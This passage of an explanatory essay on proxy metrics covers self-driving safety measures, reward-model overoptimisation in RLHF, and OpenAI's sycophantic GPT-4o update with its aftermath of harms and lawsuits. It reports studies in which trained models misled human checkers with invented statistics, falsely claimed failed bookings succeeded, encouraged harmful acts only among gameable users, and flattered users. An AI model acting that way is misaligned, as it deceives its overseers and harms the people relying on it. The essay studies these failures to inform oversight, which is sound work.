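Companies will instead report system failures, immobilised vehicles, crashes and hard braking. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) gives the proposed definition of hard braking as deceleration of more than 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and cuts a test car's speed by at least 3 m/s, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. By that definition, the car that killed Herzberg did not brake hard before it hit her, whereas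 a stop that saved her would have counted as hard braking. The DMV also collects crash reports, which should help it distinguish between the two outcomes. A company that set its engineers a target for fewer hard-braking events could still repeat Uber's mistake.

### Who paid, with and without a driver

Herzberg died in a test she had not agreed to join, and Uber settled with her husband and daughter. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber lost its permission to test in Arizona and closed its Tempe operation, which had employed 254 safety drivers. In late 2018, employees told Business Insider that most leaders of Uber's self-driving unit were still in place. Two years later, Uber transferred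 the unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in that company.

A driverless car has no safety driver who could be prosecuted, as Vasquez was. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reportedly paid her at least $8 million, and California suspended its driverless permits. The company also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report that left out the dragging, so some of its losses came from concealment rather than the crash itself. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

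According to Inside Global Tech, police in California have been able since 1 July 2026 to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area, which would cost it revenue even if nobody had been hurt.

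## Reward models as measures of answer quality

Bad chatbot answers aren't recorded the way crashes are, so somebody has to read each answer and judge whether it is accurate and helpful. Training a language model takes far more of these judgements than people can supply. In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers therefore train a reward model to predict the judgements and use its predictions as the score, as OpenAI explains in an account of its own methods.

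### How the training works

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, and has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developer trains the reward model on these choices. It gives every answer a number r, and predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). A lead of 1 point means 73%, and a lead of 2 points means 88%.
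3. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

During the third step, the algorithm usually subtracts a penalty for diverging from the starting model. The reward model was trained on answers like the starting model's, so its scores become less reliable as the language model's answers become less like those. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's answer probabilities differ from the starting model's. The divergence is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become, averaged over the answers the trained model gives. If a model always gives an answer that it used to give 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

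This training made models much more useful. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a 2022 result in which raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model that was not. But the reward model's score is a proxy for what people choose, which is itself a proxy for which answer is better.

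### A large model in place of people

Researchers need to know the true quality of many answers to find out when optimising against a reward model stops helping, but human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human labellers. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

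They optimised in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, mostly without the drift penalty. The second was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This requires no further training of the model and produces a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's average score set to zero, the gold scores followed these curves:

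best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first and β how strongly it bends down later. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n, which they chose using results for up to 1,000 samples, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the slope of the best-of-n curve is 1 − 0.5d, so the gold reward peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4.

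| Answers sampled | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Sixteen samples get 90% of the available benefit, and sampling until the gain vanished would take millions. Reinforcement learning can go much further from the starting model, but it uses more KL divergence for the same improvement, so values of d aren't comparable between the two methods. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, it could typically reach about 10 nats of KL divergence with reinforcement learning before true performance began to decline.

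Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Noise like that in the earlier selection example can't explain the decline, because there the true value kept rising along with the proxy. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more.

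The experiment leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want, because it defines the gold model's score as the truth. People can choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may match a gold model better than it would match people's judgments. They add that their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

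### How much the comparisons can support

Those curves come from GPT-3-era models, but later work has found the same shape in methods that skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse.

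Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer should optimise given the number of comparisons it has. They prove that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A developer can therefore optimise until the KL divergence is about equal to that logarithm, and going further risks over-optimising. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

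Because a logarithm grows slowly, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 12%, ignoring a factor for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others. To double the ceiling, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. This suggests that buying more labels of the same kind soon stops being worthwhile, at least when the true rewards follow a bell curve, as the theory assumes. The formula also held when the labels contained random errors. But the judge was again a model, so the experiment doesn't cover consistent human mistakes, such as preferring answers that only look right.

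### Answers that persuade the people checking them

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people check a model's work on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to check each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

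The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built from judgements on this kind of task and one from general preferences that users expressed on the website Chatbot Arena. The team had too few human judgements to build a reward model for programming, so it rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. This proxy matched the students' verdicts almost as closely as the students' verdicts matched each other.

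| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Checkers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two possible answers is worse than chance. The trained models invented authoritative-looking statistics and quotations, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which some incorrect programs passed.

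Two checks make other explanations less likely. Training on true correctness instead improved correctness and led the models to mislead people far less often, so the training method itself worked. The students also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't stopped trying.

The language models had about 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. The three-minute limit probably mattered too, since nobody could properly read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) in that time. The study is therefore weak evidence about careful experts, but better evidence about ordinary ratings, which often come from anonymous users who spend a minute or so on each.

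### Models that learn which users to mislead

Users tell the model about themselves, which paid raters usually don't, and companies get users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains directly on such ratings. About five months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

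Researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on conversations with users played by other language models, which also rated its replies. In a therapy setting, some users wanted support for a harmful habit and rewarded the model for giving it, and the model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use. In a booking setting, the model's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that bookings had gone through.

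The researchers then made a small minority of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This maximises the average rating, because encouraging everyone would lose approval from the other 98%, while encouraging nobody would forgo the higher ratings available from the 2%.

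Such targeting is hard to notice from averages. If only those users receive harmful replies, at most one in fifty randomly chosen conversations will contain one. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, and the difference disappeared when 2% of users were gameable.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

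This experiment doesn't show how often real users would give such ratings. The descriptions also made vulnerable users unusually easy to recognise by calling them gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the result held when the researchers removed that label. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. I think the study establishes that the incentive exists and that models can learn to act on it during training, but it doesn't estimate how large the incentive is in a commercial product.

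### Training for sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would win over an audience. The messages were based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty audience members with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each message. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the models to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The second, text feedback, also taught them to predict the audience's reasons.

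After training with text feedback, the models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against their original versions. GPT-4o then looked for harmful content, with these results for text feedback:

| Share of messages with | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
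| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

The increases came even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

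The abstract gives relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%, and it omits the fall in Llama's rate. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but according to the paper's tables, the gain came from rejection fine-tuning and the rise from text feedback. The 14.0% figure is also unreliable. El and Zou ran the detector three times on Llama's sales pitches, and two of the runs found the same rate, 2.54%, before and after training.

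A repeat of the experiment used an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. On average, populism again rose, by 19%, as did misrepresentation, by 18%. Disinformation in campaigns did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So the evidence that competition for approval increases populist rhetoric is fairly consistent, while the results for disinformation vary with the model and the audience.

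In one test, real people chose between pitches from the original and trained versions of Llama. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its result with simulated customers. This shows that the trained version's pitches persuaded people, but not that they deceived them. Unlike the simulated customers, real customers can also return a product and complain.

### Averaging several reward models

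A developer can train several reward models, together called an ensemble, and average their scores. The influential experiments on this method date from 2023 and 2024. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still recommends it because the average is less sensitive to errors peculiar to any one model.

Averaging reward models helps more when their errors are independent. In the earlier selection example, a chosen candidate's expected true value was 50% of its proxy score. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.2 and raises the expected true value to 83% of the proxy score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 and the expected true value rises to 63%. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 67%.

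Reward models trained on the same comparisons will share any mistake the raters made. If hurried raters approve of invented statistics, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, every model in the ensemble can learn to approve of them too. Collecting fresh comparisons as the language model changes helps make scores for unfamiliar answers more reliable, but it does not correct the raters' own weaknesses. Gao and colleagues calculate that this should delay the decline in the gold score, but they did not test it.

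### When a drift penalty fails

Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty prevented some over-optimisation but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though they cautioned that other training settings might change this.

The failure that Kwa and colleagues proved for heavy-tailed errors occurs when a model behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally gives an answer that the reward model greatly overrates. Suppose the starting model gives an answer overrated by more than t points with probability 1/t². A trained model can raise its average score by at least 10 points by giving such answers with probability 10/t. Its KL divergence from the starting model is then about 0.08 nats for t = 1,000 and only about 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000. As t grows, the gain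 stays the same while the divergence shrinks towards zero, and the other answers need not improve. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the divergence would instead rise with t, because extreme errors would be far rarer.

The researchers' measurements, on two reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, are now historical. When they searched for text that the larger model overrated, they found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They also note that capping the reward prevents this kind of failure. Their reassuring result for light-tailed errors requires the errors to be independent of quality, which they think is probably untrue in practice.

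Recent surveys disagree about how general the problem is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says aggressive optimisation against an imperfect proxy "inevitably harms" true quality once the KL divergence is high, and recommends combining drift limits with better rewards. Ulurmak and Kurban treat the proxy's divergence from true quality as something to measure case by case. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since Kwa and colleagues describe conditions under which quality keeps rising. But developers rarely know whether those conditions hold, so in practice both positions lead to checking the model during training.

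### Written rubrics

A developer can have a language model check an answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, instead of asking which answer is better overall. A rubric for medical questions might require an answer to name the common side effects, give a dose and say when to see a doctor. People can read the rubric and object to it, which they can't do with the parameters of a reward model.

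The list can still leave things out. An answer could meet all three requirements and give the wrong dose. Adding "the dose is correct" helps only if the checking model knows the correct dose. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly point out that having models judge answers against written principles can reduce human labeling, but people still choose the principles.

Williams and colleagues tested four ways to filter their training data, one of which used a set of written principles. None was clearly the best, and the judging model detected open encouragement of drug use much more easily than a subtle attempt to discourage someone from a booking.

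### Tests withheld from training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers not to trust a high reward score and to check the finished model with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, offer a theory of such checks. They replace the single objective with a large collection of requirements, each with its own measure, set of situations and threshold for acceptable performance. A self-driving system might have to imitate human drivers well enough on ordinary roads and also avoid collisions in rare emergencies. Once it imitates human drivers well enough, imitating them better can't make up for failing the collision requirement.

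The developer trains on some requirements and tests on others drawn independently from the same collection. If the model performs much worse on the test requirements, it has learned to satisfy the particular requirements it saw in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that measuring the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples by their simplest method. At higher precision, a more elaborate method needs fewer examples than the simple one. The difference is an average of squared shortfalls on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model that met its training requirements but missed every new one by 0.3 would show a difference of only 0.09 and could go undetected.

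The theory assumes that the collection represents what people want, and its creators acknowledge that choosing it well remains an open problem. The choice matters because, in the earlier experiments, even tests that were not used in training missed failures. Incorrect programs passed the tests that Wen and colleagues' students wrote. Williams and colleagues' models did well on publicly available safety tests because those tests contained no users like the ones the models had learned to mislead. The researchers found the failures only when they compared the question-answering model's answers with ones that several readers had agreed on without a time limit, and examined the chatbot's replies to vulnerable users separately from its replies to everyone else.

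## Thumbs-up ratings and return visits as measures of help in ChatGPT

In Williams and colleagues' experiment, language models simulated the users. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. The updated model flattered people, validated their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

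### How the update came to favour flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, so an answer that loses points on one can make them up on another.

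The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into an unpromising café. On a scale from 0 to 1, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

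| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If a change gives approval 20% of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one. A second change of the same size makes the flattering answer score higher, and training then makes flattery more likely.

User approval had shaped GPT-4o well before April. In passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *The Wall Street Journal*) describes a training method known inside OpenAI as LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did little better on internal tests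 of science and reasoning. But users loved the model, so engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

### The tests that looked good

Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of test questions, which it describes as a proxy for the model's usefulness. It also runs safety tests, A/B tests the model on a small group of users, and asks expert staff to talk to it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it.

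The update generally did well on the fixed tests, and people in the A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B result was weak evidence, though, because the test measured thumbs-up ratings and OpenAI had just trained the model to get them.

For their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that some colleagues couldn't see why usage should matter. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important metric.

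Engineers had built many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it seemed off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI describes a less clear warning. It says that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning from people who had tried the model and good metrics from users, and it relied on the metrics. The company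 has since called this "the wrong call".

### A partial rollback

Users outside the test complained immediately. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG became the default again, and OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default model until August.

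OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on checks. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Letting staff overrule a good score is probably the stronger remedy. When advice soon proves wrong, long-term satisfaction is a better proxy than a thumbs-up, because the user will eventually regret following the advice. It is less useful if the flattery itself keeps people satisfied.

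### What a return visit can show

In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It said it also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

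Unlike watch time, return visits don't penalise a quick, useful answer. But a person may come back every day because the chatbot helps with their work, because they are lonely, or because it is the only adviser who agrees with them. A count of returning users doesn't distinguish between these reasons. HH is the only version for which outsiders can compare the return rate with OpenAI's own later judgement, and it did well on return rate.

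### Eleven models and 2,405 people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common flattery is and how it affects people. They first gave three kinds of text to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. A language model then judged whether each answer approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

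- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' approval rate was 48% higher than that of human advisers, who approved 39% of the time.
- The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. On 2,000 posts where readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature or lying about a deadline, the approval rate was 47%.

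The paper's headline finding is that AI approves of users' actions 49% more often than people do. This appears to be an average gap in percentage points, since the human approval rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. The median model gave such an answer to 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements, so the endorsement rate of nearly half for harmful acts applies only to those that got a clear answer.

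Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot for eight turns. The flattering chatbot gave users approval about as often as leading commercial models do.

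Participants used seven-point scales to rate how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference the flattering version made to these ratings.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
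| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or to an AI | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Neither the tone of the reply nor telling people that it came from an AI made a significant difference to either outcome. Controlling for age, personality and attitudes to AI barely changed the results, so the effect was not confined to gullible users. It was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

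Participants also trusted the flattering version more, rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title covers the first and third experiments and reports a 9% difference in rated quality in both.

These effects are large for a single exchange, but the experiments measured intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. The experiments compared flattery with disagreement, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more sure of themselves and how much from disagreement making them less sure. The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is the best guide to ordinary use.

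### Why approval ratings miss the harm

A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of an answer at the moment of reading it. In these experiments, the flattering answer changed the judgement the user needed to notice the problem. If the chatbot has persuaded a user that they were right, they have no reason to mark it down for saying so. More ratings or more careful raters would not help, because the users would already be reporting their opinions accurately.

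The other person in the quarrel is also harmed but can't rate the response. If a husband never apologises to his wife, she doesn't appear in OpenAI's data unless she asks ChatGPT about it herself, and his next visit still counts in the product's favour.

Severe harm to a few users is also hard to detect in approval ratings because its effect can be smaller than the sampling error. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 10,000 users on each version, that rate would be about seven people per version. If an update doubled the number to 14, and all seven additional people gave a thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points. With 80% approval and one rating per user, the standard error of the difference between the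 two versions' approval rates would be about 0.57 points, eight times as large.

Some of those seven might well give a thumbs-up. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received a stream of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. A rating system would have recorded these emails as praise, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries treat them as one of the first signs of trouble.

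### People in crisis and the people around them

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March 2025 and died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

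Some of the harm has fallen on users' relatives, at least one of whom died. In August 2025 a Connecticut man killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself after a series of delusional conversations with ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) quotes the man's son as saying that his father had talked only to "an AI that affirmed every thought he had".

The conversations and deaths in these cases are documented, but their cause is much harder to establish. OpenAI's own account is good evidence that training on user ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and the experiments show that sycophancy distorts people's judgement in everyday disputes. No study has shown how many crises it caused. Some of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 would have become psychotic or suicidal anyway, and the 0.07% estimate has no comparison group. HH was in general use for only a few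 days, and Raine's conversations about suicide began before its release, so the April update can explain few of these cases. GG and the earlier training on user preferences may matter more.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safety measures could "degrade" in long conversations, a separate defect that might have harmed the same people even if the company had never trained on thumbs-up ratings. A month-long study of 981 people, which OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most. Heavy use may cause harm, people who are already struggling may use ChatGPT more, or both.

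Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had foreseen the general risk years earlier. After people became attached to another firm's chatbots built on OpenAI's technology, she tested that technology with questions about suicide and eating disorders. Krueger, who has since left the company, told the *Times* that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI's investigators, meanwhile, were searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and had not begun to look for distress.

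### Safer models and a target for daily users

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory also found it much improved in simulated crises, but weaker when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. In December 2025, OpenAI reported further gains for GPT-5.2 on prompts about suicide, self-harm and mental health. These tests deal with crises, so they don't show whether newer models still take the user's side in an ordinary quarrel.

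Making ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced engagement, according to Platformer, whose author discloses that his partner works at the rival company Anthropic. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began to let people choose a friendlier personality.

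That month Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This target doesn't show that OpenAI weakened any safeguard, and a better product can raise daily use. But flattery raises it too, and HH had done well on a similar metric six months earlier. OpenAI missed a different growth target, one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

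GPT-4o stayed available in the consumer app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Bowen Wan, whose parents are suing OpenAI, died the day before. They allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her epilepsy medicine and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed the withdrawal. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

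### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Raine's parents sued in August 2025. According to the Lithuanian outlet tv3.lt's *„ChatGPT“ susilaukė teisėsaugos dėmesio*, seven more suits followed in California that November, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Forty-two state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

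On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Its complaint uses OpenAI's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o's sycophancy (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). The same month, New York's attorney general demanded documents on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, among other subjects (Ynet, *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*). OpenAI said it was cooperating with the states' investigation.

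On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, for calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they want court orders to change how ChatGPT treats young users, as well as penalties, damages and the profits made from young people who came to harm.

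OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* adds that all the alleged incidents may predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. Common Sense Media has said that some of those safeguards don't work as intended.

Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October. Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for $2 billion (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). Oregon's complaint makes the strongest allegation about intent, that OpenAI "deliberately engineered" sycophantic responses to hook users (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*, 2026). The public evidence fits a lesser charge better. OpenAI relied on metrics that reward flattery and overrode its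 own staff's doubts, but it also withdrew HH within days. A company that rewards approval and doesn't test for flattery can train a flattering model without anyone intending to.

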